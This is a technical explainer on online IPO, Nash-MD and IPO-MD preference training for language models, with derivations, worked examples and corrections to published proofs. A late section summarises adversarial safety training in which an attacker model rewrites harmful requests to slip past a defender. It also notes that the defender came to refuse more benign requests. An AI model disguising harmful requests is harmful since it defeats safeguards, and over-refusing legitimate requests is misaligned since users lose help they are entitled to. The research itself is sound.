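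### Gradient through one response or two

Two methods with the same average update can differ in how noisy each update is. The policy-gradient form of self-play samples y and y' and uses

∇log π(y) ( p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ s(y) )

Here y' serves only as an opponent, and nothing adjusts its probability directly. Online IPO, scaled to the same average, uses

½ ( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y') ) f(y, y')

so a single comparison raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other. Calandriello and colleagues call losses of this kind contrastive and suggest that they may use data more efficiently.

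Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) show in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the gradient of the sampled online IPO loss is, up to scaling and clipping, a pairwise REINFORCE estimate. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies each response's score function by its payoff, usually after subtracting a baseline from the payoff to reduce noise. The baseline doesn't change the average gradient estimate as long as it doesn't depend on the response whose probability is being adjusted. In online IPO, the other response's log-ratio serves as the baseline, and Tiapkin and colleagues interpret this as a leave-one-out baseline with a group of two.

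Proposition D.1 gives a condition under which the contrastive form has variance no higher than ∇log π(y) f(y, y'), the same expression with the gradient through one response:

E_{y,y'∼π}[ ∇log π(y) · ∇log π(y') f(y, y')² ] ≥ 0

Roughly, on pairs where f is large, parameter changes that make y more likely should also tend to make y' more likely. This seems plausible because two answers to the same prompt often share vocabulary and structure, but Calandriello and colleagues don't measure it.

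The condition is stronger than the conclusion requires. The contrastive estimate is the average of two one-response estimates with equal variance V and covariance c, so its variance is (V + c)/2. Under the condition, c is at most zero, so the variance is at most V/2. Even without the condition, c can't exceed V, so the contrastive estimate's variance is never greater than V.

Neither result shows that online IPO is less noisy than self-play as Nash-MD-PG implements it. In Proposition D.1, the one-response estimate uses the same f, which includes the other response's log-ratio, whereas the usual self-play estimate contains only s(y). Calandriello and colleagues say only that their two expressions resemble those of the actual algorithms.

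Either method's estimate can have the higher variance. Suppose annotators are indifferent between two responses, the current policy gives each a probability of 50%, and the reference gives them 20% and 80%. Both estimates then average to the same pull back towards the reference, but online IPO's has nearly ten times the variance, because half its pairs contain the same response twice and contribute nothing, so the other half have to contribute double. In the game between B and C, however, f is zero for every pair at equilibrium, so online IPO's updates stop if the preference model returns exact probabilities, while self-play's keep fluctuating around zero. In the cycle of A, B and C, no policy can match all three preferences, so individual pairs still produce nonzero updates at equilibrium and only their average is zero.

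### Full support

The proof of Proposition 4.1 assumed that every response has positive probability. Horwitz and colleagues write the IPO gradient in a form that shows why. For a policy with one logit per response, it is a matrix that depends only on how the pairs come up, multiplied by the error in the fixed-point equation. When both responses come from π, the entry for response y works out as

4 π(y) [ s(y) − p(y ≻ π)/τ − average of the same quantity over π ]

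The bracket measures how far y is from satisfying the equilibrium condition, and π(y) multiplies it. A response with zero probability therefore has zero gradient, even if its probability should be higher. If a policy always answers A, training only compares A with itself, so the updates never reflect that C beats A 70% of the time.

Softmax probabilities can't be exactly zero, but they can be small enough to cause problems. With probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, the example's policy is far from equilibrium, yet the gradient with respect to the logits is about a twentieth as large as at the uniform start. C appears in only about one sampled pair in 500.

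Online sampling fixes the worst flaw in offline IPO, which is that probability can build up on responses that are never compared. If a fixed dataset compares only responses A and B, a policy that gives a third response, C, 99% probability can have as low a loss as the true optimum. Online, that policy would produce C in nearly every pair, and the gradient would correct it. Online IPO can still miss good responses that the policy hardly ever produces.

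### A sufficiently flexible policy

Proposition 4.2 holds for any differentiable policy, but Proposition 4.1 requires one that can adjust each response's probability separately. For example, a model might be able to raise or lower the probability of A but always make B and C equally likely. For any such policy, A's win probability is 0.1 higher than the average of B's and C's. At τ = 0.1, the gradient is therefore zero when A is e times as likely as each of the others, which gives probabilities of about (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) for A, B and C.

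This is also the policy that offline IPO learned from uniform data, and always answering C still beats it about 55% of the time. Online sampling has not improved on it because that would require moving probability from B to C, and the model has no parameter for doing so. The policy is an equilibrium only of a smaller game in which both players have the same restriction.

A large language model is far more flexible than this, but it uses the same weights for every prompt. Training averages the gradient over prompts, so the average can be zero because a change to the weights that would help on one prompt would do equal harm on another. The fixed-point equation then does not hold for either prompt.

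Tiapkin and colleagues state what a positive result would require. The payoff isn't concave in the parameters of a neural network, so they say that global convergence can't be guaranteed without further structure. Their assumption is a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality:

‖gradient‖² + ε ≥ 2m × suboptimality

Suboptimality here is the largest amount by which any opponent's regularised payoff exceeds 1/2, so it is zero only at the equilibrium. If the inequality holds with a reasonably large m and a small ε, a small gradient implies that the policy is close to equilibrium. The inequality has been verified for a single prompt with a separate logit for each response. It has also been extended to parameterisations in which moving the parameters in any direction appreciably changes the policy, where ε accounts for payoffs that the model can't represent. In the example with B and C tied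 together, the gradient is zero and the suboptimality is about 0.025, so ε has to account for all of it.

Nobody has shown that a transformer satisfies these conditions during fine-tuning. The equilibrium claim is a theorem for policies with free logits and a well-motivated approximation for language models. Whether training reaches the fixed point, even with free logits, is a separate problem.

### The judge's equilibrium

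When a preference model supplies the preference probabilities p, the Nash equilibrium is defined by that model's preferences. It matches the equilibrium under the annotators' preferences only to the extent that the model and the annotators agree.

The proof also requires p(y ≻ y') and p(y' ≻ y) to sum to 1. A language model judge may violate this by favouring whichever answer it reads first. Online IPO is fairly robust to this bias because each order is equally likely and the loss gives the second response whatever weight the first doesn't get, so the two orders average out in expectation. If the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.95 when A comes first and 0.85 when A comes second, training behaves as if p(A ≻ B) were 0.9.

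Errors that don't depend on the order remain. Suppose the judge estimates p(C ≻ A) as 0.6 when the annotators' value is 0.7, and is right about the other two pairs. The equilibrium at τ = 0.1 moves to about (0.478, 0.159, 0.363). By the judge's estimates, no single response beats this policy more than 52.7% of the time. Among annotators, always answering C would beat this policy 54.8% of the time, which is almost as often as always answering C beats the offline policy learned from uniform data. A ten-point error on one pair therefore cancels most of the benefit of finding the equilibrium, and the training signal can't reveal the error because it comes only from the judge.

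Online sampling may make this worse. The preference model was trained on responses from earlier policies, and online training moves the current policy towards whatever that model rates highly, including responses it overrates. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most analyses take the game as fixed and known. When the preferences must be learned, the data need to cover both the responses that might be good and the opponents that would expose badly estimated parts of the game. Sampling from the current policy does not guarantee coverage of either. Horwitz and colleagues raise a related open question for their own version of the game: how a judge's systematic biases carry over into the equilibrium.

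## How the online IPO update relates to mirror descent and Nash-MD

On average, each online IPO update raises the current policy's payoff against a frozen copy of itself. Calandriello and colleagues make a broader claim in their abstract, that IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' algorithm for finding the regularised equilibrium. Nash-MD is a variant of mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, but neither Nash-MD nor mirror descent generally takes the same steps as online IPO. Zhou and colleagues' generalisation of the IPO loss covers all three updates, which makes their differences easy to locate.

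### Mirror descent with a KL distance

The simplest way to improve a policy is to add to each response's probability an amount proportional to its gradient. This can make some probabilities negative, so the result must be projected back onto the set of valid distributions. Zhou and colleagues point out that this projection is intractable for neural networks. Mirror descent avoids the projection by measuring step size with a distance suited to the problem, usually the KL divergence for probability distributions.

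Let π_t be the policy after t steps, s_t(y) = log( π_t(y) / π_ref(y) ) its log-ratios, and η the step size. The next policy is the π that maximises

η Σ_y π(y) [ p(y ≻ π_t) − τ s_t(y) ] − KL(π ‖ π_t)

The sum is a linear approximation to the player's payoff against π_t, leaving out constants, and the KL term keeps the next policy close to the current one. The method is called online mirror descent (OMD) because the opponent changes at every step, which changes the payoff.

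The solution multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of η times the bracket, then rescales. In log-probabilities,

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η p(y ≻ π_t) + c

where c is the same for every response. Subtracting log π_ref(y) from both sides gives

s_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) s_t(y) + ητ [ p(y ≻ π_t) / τ ] + c

The square bracket contains the log-ratio of y under the best response to π_t, up to a constant. Mirror descent therefore moves the log-ratios a fraction ητ of the way from the current policy to its best response. Only the equilibrium policy is its own best response, so it is the only policy this update leaves unchanged.

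In the three-response example, the best response to the uniform reference is (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) for A, B and C. With τ = 0.1 and η = 1, one step moves the log-ratios a tenth of the way to this best response and gives (0.356, 0.322, 0.322).

### Nash-MD changes the opponent

Munos and colleagues show that the mirror-descent update can also be written as the maximiser of

η p(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π ‖ m_t), where m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ)

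The policy m_t is a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, which averages their log-probabilities with weights 1 − ητ and ητ, respectively. In this form, the reference policy no longer appears in the payoff and affects the update only by changing the policy from which the KL term is measured.

Nash-MD uses the same mixture as the opponent as well, and maximises

η p(π ≻ m_t) − KL(π ‖ m_t)

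In log-probabilities, its update is

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η p(y ≻ m_t) + c

The Nash-MD update differs from the mirror-descent update only in using p(y ≻ m_t) in place of p(y ≻ π_t). When the current policy is the reference policy, the mixture m_t is too, so both methods take the same first step from there. Their updates differ once the policy has moved. Munos and colleagues made the change to get a stronger guarantee that the final policy converges.

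With a fixed step size, Nash-MD stops near the equilibrium, at a policy that is a best response to the mixture rather than to itself. In the example with η = 1, that policy is about (0.401, 0.218, 0.380), while the equilibrium is (0.392, 0.225, 0.383). Smaller steps shrink the gap by putting less of the reference policy into the mixture, so the step sizes in the convergence theorem of Munos and colleagues fall towards zero.

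### Separating the pairs from the opponents

In the original online IPO, the two sampled responses do two jobs. They are the responses whose log-ratios the loss adjusts, and each is also the opponent that the other is scored against. Zhou and colleagues split these jobs between two distributions. Their generalised loss draws a pair (y, y') from a pair distribution ρ and scores both responses against an opponent distribution μ:

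L(ρ, μ) = E_{(y,y')∼ρ} [ ( s(y) − s(y') − ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ) ) / τ )² ]

The target for each pair is the gap that the best response to μ would have, so the targets are always consistent with one another. If μ is uniform in the three-response example, the targets are 1 for A over B, 0 for B over C and −1 for C over A, which sum to zero around the loop. A policy can therefore meet every target and bring the loss to zero, unlike with the averaged labels in offline IPO.

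The gradient is easiest to see for a policy with one logit θ_y per response, so that π(y) ∝ exp(θ_y). The normalising constant cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another. Let P be the table of preference probabilities written as a matrix, so that the entries of the vector Pμ are the win probabilities p(y ≻ μ), and let

v = θ − θ_ref − Pμ/τ

The quantity being squared in the loss is then just v_y − v_y'. If e_y is the vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere, this difference equals (e_y − e_y')ᵀ v. Squaring it and averaging over pairs gives

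L(ρ, μ) = vᵀ Σ(ρ) v, where Σ(ρ) = E_{(y,y')∼ρ} [ (e_y − e_y')(e_y − e_y')ᵀ ]

In online training, ρ or μ may depend on the current policy, but a stop-gradient holds both fixed during differentiation. The gradient is therefore

∇L = 2 Σ(ρ) ( θ − θ_ref − Pμ/τ )

The opponent distribution μ appears only in the bracket, which measures how far the policy is from the best response to μ. When the entries of v are all equal, the policy is that best response, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the policy.

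The pair distribution ρ appears only in the matrix Σ(ρ), and Σ(ρ)v = 0 exactly when v has the same value for every two responses that ρ can pair. So any pair distribution gives the same solution as long as its pairs link all the responses, directly or through a chain. With three responses, for example, comparing only A with B and B with C is enough. In offline IPO, leaving out pairs can change the solution, because the same comparisons also supply the targets.

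The win probabilities in the loss are averages over μ, so training has to estimate them. Zhou and colleagues sample a third response y'' from μ and have the judge compare both y and y' with it. They prove that the resulting gradient is correct on average, since the target enters the gradient linearly and can be replaced with an unbiased estimate. Each update then needs three responses and two comparisons. The original online IPO needs only two responses and one comparison, because both responses come from μ and each can serve as the sampled opponent for the other.

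### Uniform pairs give exact mirror descent

Suppose there are n possible responses and ρ picks both members of a pair uniformly and independently. Then

Σ(ρ) = (2/n²)( nI − J )

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. Multiplying v by nI − J subtracts the average entry from each entry and scales the result by n, so the gradient is 4/n times v, plus a constant that doesn't affect the policy. With a learning rate of ητn/4, one gradient step gives

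θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ητ( θ_t − θ_ref − Pμ/τ ) + c = (1 − ητ) θ_t + ητ θ_ref + η Pμ + c

The online IPO update is exactly the mirror-descent update when the opponent distribution μ is the current policy π_t, and exactly the Nash-MD update when μ is the mixture m_t. Both equivalences hold even for large steps.

Mirror descent defines each new policy as the solution to an optimisation problem. With a neural network, people usually take a few gradient steps on that inner problem and then move on to the next one. Zhou and colleagues argue that the errors from these incomplete solutions build up, and that convergence proofs usually ignore them. Their loss replaces the inner problem with a single gradient step.

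The match is exact only for policies with a separate logit for each response. In a language model, a gradient step changes shared weights, so raising one response's probability also changes the probabilities of others. The chain rule puts another matrix in front of Σ(ρ), so the update is generally no longer a mirror-descent step.

Uniform sampling isn't practical for language models, since nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless. Zhou and colleagues aim instead to sample uniformly from the meaningful responses to a prompt. They approximate this by sampling from the current policy at temperature 2, choosing each token from the ten most likely. A temperature of 2 replaces each token's probability with its square root before rescaling. The resulting distribution is flatter but far from uniform, and it still changes with the policy. Their method for language models is therefore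 somewhere between uniform and on-policy sampling.

### Pairs from the policy give an ordinary policy gradient

In the original online IPO, both responses come from the current policy. The matrix is then

Σ(ρ) = 2( diag(π) − ππᵀ )

This gives the gradient from the previous section, in which π(y) multiplies the entry for response y. That factor slows updates to the probability of every rare response, as well as those with zero probability. From the policy (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), with ητ = 0.1, one mirror-descent step multiplies the odds of C against A by about 2.4, while one step of the original online IPO at the same learning rate multiplies them by 1.006.

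The next table shows one exact step from the less extreme policy (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1. All four rows use a step size of η = 5, so ητ = 0.5, which is large enough to make the differences visible. The mixture gives the reference policy a weight of 0.5.

| Pair distribution | Opponent distribution | Update | Policy after one step (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Current policy | Mirror descent | 0.593, 0.044, 0.363 |
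| Uniform | Mixture | Nash-MD | 0.667, 0.081, 0.252 |
| Current policy | Current policy | Original online IPO | 0.721, 0.097, 0.182 |
| Current policy | Mixture | Nash-MD-PG | 0.728, 0.113, 0.159 |

All four updates move probability from A to C, but the two with on-policy pairs move less. Those two also differ from the others in direction, so a higher learning rate would not make them match. Mirror descent raises the odds of A against B from 8 to about 13, since A does much better than B against the current policy. The original online IPO lowers them to about 7.4. Both A and B have more probability than they should, and B's excess is larger in log terms, but A's logit falls further because A appears in far more pairs.

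The matrix diag(π) − ππᵀ is also the Fisher information of the policy, which measures how much a small change in the logits changes the policy in KL divergence. A natural gradient method multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of this matrix, which here cancels the weighting by π(y) and leaves the mirror-descent step. So with one logit per response, the original online IPO follows the ordinary policy gradient, while mirror descent follows the natural gradient of the same payoff.

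The two updates are also related through mirror descent's inner problem. The term KL(π ‖ π_t) is minimized at π = π_t, so its gradient there is zero. A single gradient step from π_t is therefore unaffected by this term and follows only the gradient of the payoff, as in self-play and the original online IPO. Solving the inner problem completely gives mirror descent. This is a reasonable way to understand the remark by Munos and colleagues that online IPO "offers a deep-learning version of OMD".

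It isn't obvious which pair distribution is better for a language model. Flatter sampling should find good responses that the policy rarely gives, but most rare responses are rare because they are bad, and the preference model may also misjudge them. Sampling from the policy concentrates the comparisons on responses that users would see.

Zhou and colleagues compared flattened pairs with on-policy pairs when fine-tuning a model with 2 billion parameters, drawing opponents from the current policy in both cases. The version with flattened pairs won about 58% of comparisons against the other. This is some evidence for flatter sampling, but they used the same preference model for training and evaluation. They also trained both versions for the same number of epochs, so the winner may just have learned faster. That is plausible because the two versions have the same fixed point in the idealised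 theory.

### What "equivalent" means

Nash-MD-PG, in the last row of the table, is the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD that Munos and colleagues used for language models. It samples y from the current policy and its opponent y' from a geometric mixture that gives the reference policy weight β. In Nash-MD this weight equals ητ, so it depends on the step size, but in Nash-MD-PG it is set separately. With one logit per response, the expected update is τ/4 times the descent direction of the generalised IPO loss, with pairs drawn from the current policy and opponents from the mixture.

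When β = 0, the opponent is the current policy, and the expected update has the same direction as the original online IPO update. This is the self-play result of Calandriello and colleagues (Proposition 4.2).

IPO and Nash-MD are equivalent in two respects. The regularised Nash equilibrium is both the fixed point of online IPO and the policy that Nash-MD approaches as its steps shrink. Online IPO's expected update also points in the same direction as that of Nash-MD-PG with no mixing.

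The second fact is weaker than it sounds, because setting β = 0 removes the mixture opponent, which is the only difference between Nash-MD and mirror descent. The result is self-play, which can be described without mentioning Nash-MD. The body of the paper by Calandriello and colleagues claims only an equivalence with self-play, which is a more careful claim than the one at the start of its abstract.

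Online IPO also doesn't follow the same trajectory as Nash-MD. From (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the two updates in the table lead to clearly different policies, both because the opponents differ and because online IPO weights each response by its probability. A convergence proof for Nash-MD therefore doesn't show that online IPO converges. IPO-MD adds the mixture to online IPO, but it draws the pairs as well as the opponents from the mixture, so its updates match neither Nash-MD nor Nash-MD-PG when β is positive.

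### Different methods called "online IPO"

Later papers use the name "online IPO" for different samplers. Zhou and colleagues apply it to any version of their generalised loss in which the pairs, the opponents or both come from the current policy. Taken literally, this definition includes the expected update of Nash-MD-PG and excludes IPO-MD with a positive β. Their experiments compare two versions, Online IPO 1 and Online IPO 2.

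| Source and name | Pairs | Opponents | Idealised update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calandriello and colleagues: Online IPO | Current policy | Current policy | Policy gradient of self-play |
| Zhou and colleagues: Online IPO 1 (OMD) | Uniform | Current policy | Mirror descent |
| Zhou and colleagues: Online IPO 2 | Current policy | Current policy | Policy gradient of self-play |
| Horwitz and colleagues: Online IPO/OMD | Uniform | Current policy | Mirror descent |

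The original method is Online IPO 2, which Zhou and colleagues credit to Calandriello and colleagues, among others. Horwitz and colleagues also credit their version to Calandriello and colleagues but describe it as using uniformly sampled pairs, which makes it Online IPO 1. This appears to be a mistake, because Calandriello and colleagues define the loss with both responses drawn from the current policy, and in their experiments they sample two new responses from that policy for each prompt.

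The mislabelling also affects how published results about online IPO should be interpreted. Horwitz and colleagues say that online IPO converges only on average, while its latest policy cycles around the equilibrium. Even if that is true of mirror descent, it doesn't establish how the original online IPO behaves, because the original weights its updates differently and follows another path. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the evidence about the original method is in the results for Online IPO 2, since Online IPO 1 is a different method that needs a third response for every pair.

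## IPO-MD: sampling from a mixture with the reference policy

Online IPO compares only responses sampled from the current policy, so it learns slowly about responses that policy now rarely gives. Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which samples both responses in every pair from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. The mixture comes from Nash-MD, which uses it only to sample the opponent's response.

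### The mixture and the loss

For a weight β between 0 and 1, the geometric mixture is

m_β(y) = π(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference, a policy of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives a mixture of about (0.586, 0.207, 0.207).

The loss is the online IPO loss with a different sampler:

E_{y,y'∼SG[m_β]} [ p(y ≻ y') ( s(y) − s(y') − 1/(2τ) )² + p(y' ≻ y) ( s(y') − s(y) − 1/(2τ) )² ]

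The log-ratios s(y) still compare π, not the mixture, with π_ref. IPO-MD therefore trains π on samples from the mixture, which makes it an off-policy method.

Sampling from the mixture makes rare responses appear more often. When the policy is (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), C appears in about one online IPO pair in 500. Under the mixture, it appears in about one in 210 at β = 0.125 and one in 17 at β = 0.5. The gain depends on the reference policy giving C a reasonable probability.

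At β = 0, the mixture is the current policy and IPO-MD is online IPO. At β = 1, the mixture is π_ref, so training finds the best response to the reference policy. This is offline IPO's objective with μ = π_ref, but training can keep sampling new pairs for the preference model to label rather than being limited to a fixed dataset.

Calandriello and colleagues note that mixing with μ instead, as π^(1−β) μ^β, would interpolate between online IPO at β = 0 and offline IPO at β = 1. However, μ is often unavailable. A dataset contains responses from μ, but forming the mixture also requires μ's probabilities for new responses.

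### Where training comes to rest

The fixed-point argument for online IPO carries over, with m_β in place of π as the source of the data. With full support and a free logit for each response, the gradient is zero only at the best response to m_β, so a fixed point π* and its mixture m* satisfy

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ m*) / τ )

Unless β is 0, this is generally not the equilibrium condition, because π* is a best response to its mixture and not to itself. Proposition 5.2 identifies the game that m* solves. Raise both sides to the power 1 − β and multiply by π_ref(y)^β. The left-hand side becomes m*(y), up to scaling, and the powers of π_ref on the right combine into one:

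m*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( (1 − β) p(y ≻ m*) / τ )

So the mixture m* is a best response to itself at regularisation strength τ/(1 − β), which makes it the Nash equilibrium of a more strongly regularised game. The trained policy π* is the best response to m* at the original strength τ. Each regularised game has only one equilibrium, so for β below 1 there is only one possible m*, and hence only one π*.

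The same algebra applies to mixing with μ. The mixture is then the equilibrium, at regularization strength τ/(1 − β), of a game whose reference policy is a mixture proportional to π_ref^(1−β) μ^β.

The table shows the solutions to these equations for the three-response game with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy. The last column gives the single response that beats the trained policy most often.

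| β | τ/(1 − β) | Mixture m* (A, B, C) | Trained policy π* (A, B, C) | Best reply to π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.392, 0.225, 0.383 | 0.392, 0.225, 0.383 | A, 51.3% |
| 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.396, 0.229, 0.375 | 0.404, 0.216, 0.380 | C, 51.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.400, 0.255, 0.345 | 0.465, 0.189, 0.345 | C, 53.6% |
| 1 | infinite | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | C, 55.2% |

A small β barely changes the result. A large one moves the trained policy towards the offline solution and makes it easier to beat.

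The trained policy also ends up further from the reference as β rises, although its training data stay closer. At β = 0.5 its KL divergence from π_ref is about 0.060, compared with 0.028 for online IPO. Response A does better against a near-uniform opponent than against the equilibrium policy, so the best response favours A more heavily. "Stronger regularisation" therefore describes the mixture, not the trained policy. With only two responses the opponent doesn't matter, so π* is the same for every β.

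In their summarisation experiments, Calandriello and colleagues got the best results from IPO-MD with τ = 1 and β = 0.125. With these settings, the mixture is the equilibrium at τ ≈ 1.14 in the idealised theory. It differs little from the trained policy, because the log-ratios of two responses can differ by at most 1 under the trained policy and at most 0.875 under the mixture.

To get the equilibrium at strength τ, one could train with (1 − β)τ and then deploy the mixture of the trained policy and the reference policy. But generating each answer would require running both models, and for a language model even this only approximates the mixture.

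### The missing baseline in Proposition 5.1

Proposition 5.1 compares the gradients of IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG. Write

q(y) = p(y ≻ m_β) − τ s(y)

for a response's win probability against the mixture minus its share of the KL penalty. According to the proposition, Nash-MD-PG moves the parameters in the direction E_{y∼π}[ ∇log π(y) q(y) ], and IPO-MD moves them in the direction E_{y∼m_β}[ ∇log π(y) q(y) ], scaled by a constant. The two updates would then average the same quantity over different samples. This is nearly right, but the IPO-MD formula lacks a term.

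Expanding the squares and swapping the two responses works here as it did for online IPO, because both responses still come from the same distribution. The descent direction of the IPO-MD loss is

(4/τ) E_{y∼m_β}[ ∇log π(y) ( q(y) − b ) ], where b = 1/2 − τ E_{y'∼m_β}[ s(y') ]

The number b is the average of q under the mixture, since the mixture wins half its comparisons with itself. It acts as a baseline, so the update gives a response more probability weight only if its q is above average.

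In online IPO this baseline had no effect, because the average of ∇log π(y) is zero when y comes from π. The proof in the March 2024 preprint by Calandriello and colleagues claims that the average is also zero when y comes from the mixture. It treats ∇log m_β as (1 − β)∇log π, which would be correct if Z were constant. But Z depends on π, and differentiating it gives

E_{y∼m_β}[ ∇log π(y) ] = ∇log Z / (1 − β)

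A policy with one logit per response shows what this amounts to. The derivative of log π(y) with respect to the logit of z is 1 − π(z) when y = z and −π(z) otherwise. Averaged over the mixture, it is

m_β(z) − π(z)

This is zero for every z only when the mixture and the policy are the same, which happens when β = 0 or π = π_ref. Otherwise b has to stay in the formula.

The corrected gradient and Nash-MD-PG's gradient are both still zero at the shared fixed point, π*. The corrected gradient is zero because q(y) has the same value for every response at π*, so it equals its average, b. Nash-MD-PG's gradient is zero because it multiplies this constant q by the average score function under π, which is zero.

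At π*, the published formula, taken literally, would equal b times the difference between the mixture and the policy instead of zero. In the game between B and C, with p(B ≻ C) = 0.8, τ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the true fixed point gives B a probability of about 95.3%. Training with the proposition as stated would stop at about 71%. Most of this error comes from the 1/2 in b, which is part of q in the proof but is missing from the proposition. With the 1/2 restored but the average log-ratio still missing, training would stop at about 95.7%.

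These errors affect only the analysis, because training code differentiates the loss directly and so includes the baseline. Subtracting b from q in both formulas repairs the proposition. This leaves Nash-MD-PG's average update unchanged and corrects IPO-MD's, so both methods average the same quantity over different samples, up to the constant factor.

Zhou and colleagues' generalised loss confirms the correction. Setting both the pair and the opponent distributions to m_β gives a gradient whose entry for response y is

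4 m_β(y) [ s(y) − p(y ≻ m_β)/τ − average of the same quantity over m_β ]

The average in the bracket is the baseline. Nash-MD-PG multiplies the bracket by π(y) instead of m_β(y) and takes the average over π. So IPO-MD updates a response faster when the mixture gives it more probability than the policy does.

Part of the baseline comes from the penalty in the IPO loss. For two independent draws from the same distribution, the average of (s(y) − s(y'))² is twice the variance of s. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) makes this observation for pairs drawn from π_ref, the β = 1 case, and contrasts it with a method that penalises the average log-ratio. A variance measures deviations from an average, so its gradient contains that average, which is the term the proof sets to zero.

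### Sampling one token at a time

Sampling from the normalised mixture is hard, even though π(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β is easy to compute for a complete response y. A language model generates tokens from left to right, and the mixture's probability for the first token depends on the total weight of all responses that begin with that token. Computing these totals is as intractable as computing Z.

Calandriello and colleagues use the same approximation as Munos and colleagues did for Nash-MD-PG. For each token, they take a weighted average of the two models' logits, with weights 1 − β and β, convert it into probabilities and sample the next token from them. This requires running both models for every token, but the normalising sum covers only the vocabulary.

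The result is a different distribution, because it normalises after every token instead of once per response. Let Z_n be the normalising sum at token n, given the tokens so far. Token-by-token sampling gives a response the probability

π(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β / (Z_1 Z_2 ⋯ Z_N)

where N is the number of tokens. Each Z_n equals 1 if the two models agree about the next token and is smaller if they disagree. The true mixture divides every response by the same Z. Token-by-token sampling divides by a product that depends on the path, so it gives relatively more probability to responses that pass through points where the models disagree.

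Suppose that every response has two tokens and that both models begin with X or Y with equal probability. After X, both models give the second token the same probabilities. After Y, the current policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference policy reverses these probabilities. At β = 0.5, token-by-token sampling still begins with X half the time, as both models do. The true mixture begins with X 62.5% of the time, because no continuation of Y is likely under both models. At β = 0.125, it begins with X about 55% of the time. Real responses have many more tokens, so small discrepancies can accumulate.

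Proposition 5.2 holds only approximately when samples are drawn token by token, because training then makes the policy a best response to the sampler's distribution rather than to the geometric mixture in the proof. The two distributions are the same at β = 0 and β = 1, where the sampler uses only one of the two models.

### How much mixing helped

In Appendix B.2 of the 2024 paper, Calandriello and colleagues varied β for a 770-million-parameter summarisation model, with τ fixed at 1 and the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻⁵. They measured the win rate against a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning after 12,000, 16,000 and 20,000 steps. They chose settings away from IPO-MD's best ones to test whether the benefit of mixing depended on careful tuning, and they report that mixing helped most of the time.

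This evidence only weakly supports mixing in general. It comes from one small model and one task, and the tuning for the main comparison tried only two values of β, 0.125 and 0.25, of which 0.125 was better. With both methods at their best settings, IPO-MD and online IPO were statistically indistinguishable, so mixing may help mainly when the other settings are poor.

Calandriello and colleagues also plot training paths for several values of β in a three-response cycle much like the one here. In their printed preference table, the two probabilities sum to 0.9 instead of 1 for two of the three pairs, so the propositions do not cover the game as printed.

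### A later use in safety training

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) applies the IPO-MD loss to two separate models that train together, an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites requests to make the defender mistake harmful ones for benign ones, or the reverse. The defender should help with benign requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information. The two aims are not exact opposites, since a defender that produced gibberish would satisfy neither.

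Each model has its own squared loss. For the defender, the attacker supplies a prompt, the defender's sampler generates two responses, and a judge picks the better one. The loss then moves the gap between the two responses' log-ratios towards 1/(2τ). For the attacker, the pair consists of two rewritten prompts, which the judge compares by the defender's answers to them. In effect, each model plays the symmetric preference game against copies of itself, under conditions set by the other model.

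As printed, the two-player losses multiply the log-ratio gap by τ inside the square, but the paper's single-player IPO-MD loss does not. The extra τ is probably a misprint. With the paper's setting of τ = 0.1, it would raise the target gap from 5 to 50.

The more important change is in the sampler. Paulus and colleagues avoid token-by-token mixing because common inference software doesn't support it. Instead, they sample from a copy of each model whose weights are a moving average of the model's weights during training, which Munos and colleagues had also suggested as a substitute. The average starts at the reference policy, but the reference policy's contribution shrinks as training continues. If training converges, the averaged weights approach the current ones and the samples become on-policy. For a single model with a fixed set of prompts, the fixed point would then be that of online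 IPO at strength τ, without the shift to τ/(1 − β). This version of IPO-MD is therefore closer to online IPO with a delayed sampler.

The method made the defenders much harder to attack while largely preserving their general abilities. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the IPO-MD version reduced the success rate of a fixed set of adversarial prompts from 31.6% to 4.7%, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test stayed at 71.8%. However, the defenders also refused more benign requests that were written to look suspicious. The Qwen model's compliance with these requests fell from 100% to 91.6%, and compliance for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 98.8% to 78.8%.

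The main results use a DPO loss with the same averaged sampler, and this combination reached the same 4.7% on the Qwen model. Sampling from the current model instead raised that figure to 19.9%. But delayed sampling doesn't help every training method. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses numerical scores instead of preference pairs, the averaged sampler did worse than the current model, at 33.6% compared with 14.9%. Paulus and colleagues write that delayed sampling also helps with the IPO loss, but the figures they give for that claim come from DPO. Neither comparison tests mixing in the reference policy.

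## Whether training converges to the equilibrium

The regularised equilibrium is the only policy that online IPO leaves unchanged, but training can circle around it without ever reaching it. When preferences form a cycle, each update moves the policy towards whatever beats the current one, and something else then beats the new policy. Whether the policy converges depends largely on how far it moves before training switches to the new opponent.

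### Overshooting in the three-response game

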